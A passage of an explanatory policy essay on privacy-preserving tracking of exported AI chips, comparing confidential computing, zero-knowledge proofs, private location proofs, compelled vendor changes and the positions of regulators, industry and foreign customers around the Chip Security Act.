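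This protection depends on the company that makes the processor. If a government could force that company to vouch for a false hash, Selat might send its telemetry to a program that copied everything. Someone who extracted the processor's key could also vouch for a false hash. Confidential computing also doesn't protect the cloud company's own billing records.

### Proving one fact about a record

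A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Selat could use one to prove that its customers from China and the other listed countries rent a total of fewer than 758 H100s. It would first give BIS a hash of its customer ledger, then run a program to generate a proof that the relevant entries in that ledger add up to less than 758. BIS could check the proof without seeing any customer's name or chip count.

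Most of the research covers a much harder task, which is proving that an AI model performed a particular computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* compares a zero-knowledge system called zkLLM with a lighter method based on hashes:

| Method | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, for one run of Llama-2-7B, a small language model | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds | 183 kB |
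| Lighter method | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, then 0.007 for each value revealed | 12.44 milliseconds | About 1.7 MB, or roughly twice that with the necessary model weights |

The lighter method gives a weaker guarantee because it relies on observed properties of AI models instead of standard cryptographic assumptions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that zero-knowledge proofs require 500,000 times as much computing as the work they verify. It reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

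These proofs are still far from commercial use for large models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs. Special hardware might help, but of the 20 designs *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed, only three had been tested on machine learning, all on an older type of model. Proofs of training can at least reuse some work. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a model's published weights once and uses that commitment in every later audit.

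Selat's proof should take far less computation than any of these. It involves adding up perhaps a few hundred numbers, whereas one run of even a small language model involves billions of multiplications. The harder problem is ensuring that the ledger is accurate. If Selat has recorded a Hangzhou group's subsidiary as Singaporean, the proof will be mathematically sound but its conclusion will be wrong.

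#### Private proofs of location

*Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to location, for example to prove that a chip is in an American data centre without revealing which one.

In this scheme, verifiers send timed challenges that cover every place the chip might be. The chip encrypts its answers and adds dummy messages so that the pattern of replies looks the same wherever it is. It can then prove that it is within the permitted area without revealing where. It can also reveal the location months later, so an operator could keep a private log of where its chips had been and disclose a single entry to a court.

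The scheme is a long way from use in data centres. Earlier research showed that ordinary signals cannot securely verify a position if cheaters in several places work together, so the full version needs quantum communication. The scheme's privacy also depends on the verifiers following the rules. Existing location checks handle such collusion more simply, by relying on the secret key inside the chip.

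### Can a government order the vendor to change its software?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a government can order a vendor to collect more telemetry from now on, even if the vendor has deleted its old data. Chinese law requires network operators to give the police technical support, and the United Kingdom can order a company to keep the ability to remove encryption. US law is unsettled on how far courts can make a company write new software, but BIS can attach reporting conditions to an export licence.

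Some methods make such a change easier for outsiders to notice:

| Method | What a government might order | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no location reports | Keep the raw timings | Probably nobody outside the vendor |
| Short retention | Stop deleting | Probably nobody outside the vendor |
| Local storage with hashes | Update the monitoring program so that it uploads the files | A customer that checks the program or its outgoing traffic |
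| Customer-held keys | Change the encryption program so that it copies the key | A customer that runs the encryption on its own machines and checks the code |
| Split keys | Copy the data before encrypting them | Probably nobody outside the vendor, if the vendor does the encrypting |
| Confidential computing | Replace the program in the protected area | A customer that checks the program's hash before sending data |
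| Selective proofs | Demand the whole record | The customer, if it holds the only copy |

Changes on the customer's machines are easier to detect than changes on the vendor's. Customers can read the public source code of NVIDIA's agent and, according to NVIDIA, write sample output to their own disks, so a careful operator could find out if the agent started collecting customers' names. But inspecting the agent would not reveal whether NVIDIA had started keeping the same telemetry for ten years instead of one.

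Public source code also helps only if customers know that the program they run was built from it. One solution is a public log of the hashes of all official versions. The customer's machine would refuse any version not in the log, so a government could not secretly send a special version to Selat alone. It could still hide a change in an update for everyone, but then many more people could find it.

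A customer that notices an order may still be unable to resist it. Selat could stop sending telemetry, but Larkfield might then stop supplying chips.

### What regulators lose

A record that no foreign government can read may also be useless to the regulator that needs it. BIS could receive a "yes" for every chip in Malaysia and still not know who was using them. The remote access rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so BIS needs at least some customers' names.

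Short answers work best for operators with nothing to report. If a neocloud has no Chinese customers, BIS may accept a proof of that and an occasional audit. Selat has a Chinese customer and must apply for a licence, and BIS will want the details for the application.

Regulators also catch false reports by comparing different records. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, the American server maker. The men had allegedly sent servers to China and left non-working replicas, with labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. An inspector with recent telemetry might have asked why machines that looked normal had stopped sending data.

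The International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on checking nuclear facilities that countries had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. It now uses a much broader range of information. A regulator that can only check fixed statements about declared chips could similarly miss undeclared activity.

One compromise is to encrypt detailed records so that only the regulator can read them. Selat's servers could encrypt the telemetry with a public key that BIS publishes, and BIS would keep the private key needed to decrypt it. Larkfield's engineers in Shanghai would have nothing useful to give Chinese officials. But BIS would hold data on companies all over the world, which it could share with other US agencies and which foreign spies would want to steal.

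Another option is to release data in stages. Avellar and Grunewald suggest continuous timing checks, occasional remote inspections, and visits for high-risk exports or when something looks wrong. A vendor could handle records the same way, routinely sending yes-or-no answers and opening the customer's local files only after a failed check. This exposes much less data, but a smuggler would have time to destroy the files before the auditor arrived.

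### Supporters, industry and foreign customers

Supporters of chip tracking say chips can be tracked without violating privacy. CAIS Action Fund stresses that under the Chip Security Act, companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that on-site audits could replace online checks for data centres with no internet connection. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing more exports of chips that can verify their location and measure their use without revealing sensitive data.

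Collecting less, encryption and split keys are reasonable answers to the fear that tracking exposes a customer's work. They protect less well against compelled access, because a government can order a company to hand over the proof of location it has to collect.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. By November senators were considering adding three chip security bills, including this one, to the annual defence bill.

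Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American companies. He prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. These measures may catch more smugglers, but they would not reduce exposure to foreign governments, because vetting and monitoring produce the identity and usage records that reveal most about a customer.

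Foreign customers worry instead that the American government will be able to watch them. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that if tracking became a condition of a licence exception, US regulators could obtain the location and operating status of servers at research institutions in Europe and Asia. A Chinese university has its own reasons to make this argument, but the description is accurate for any system that sends detailed telemetry to an American company. Yes-or-no reports would partly address the objection because they would not reveal how a laboratory was using its chips.

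Customers may accept tracking anyway if it gets them chips, as the sales executive Martin interviewed was ready to do. In return, a large buyer might be able to insist on local storage or on holding its own encryption keys, but a small neocloud will probably have to accept the chipmaker's terms.
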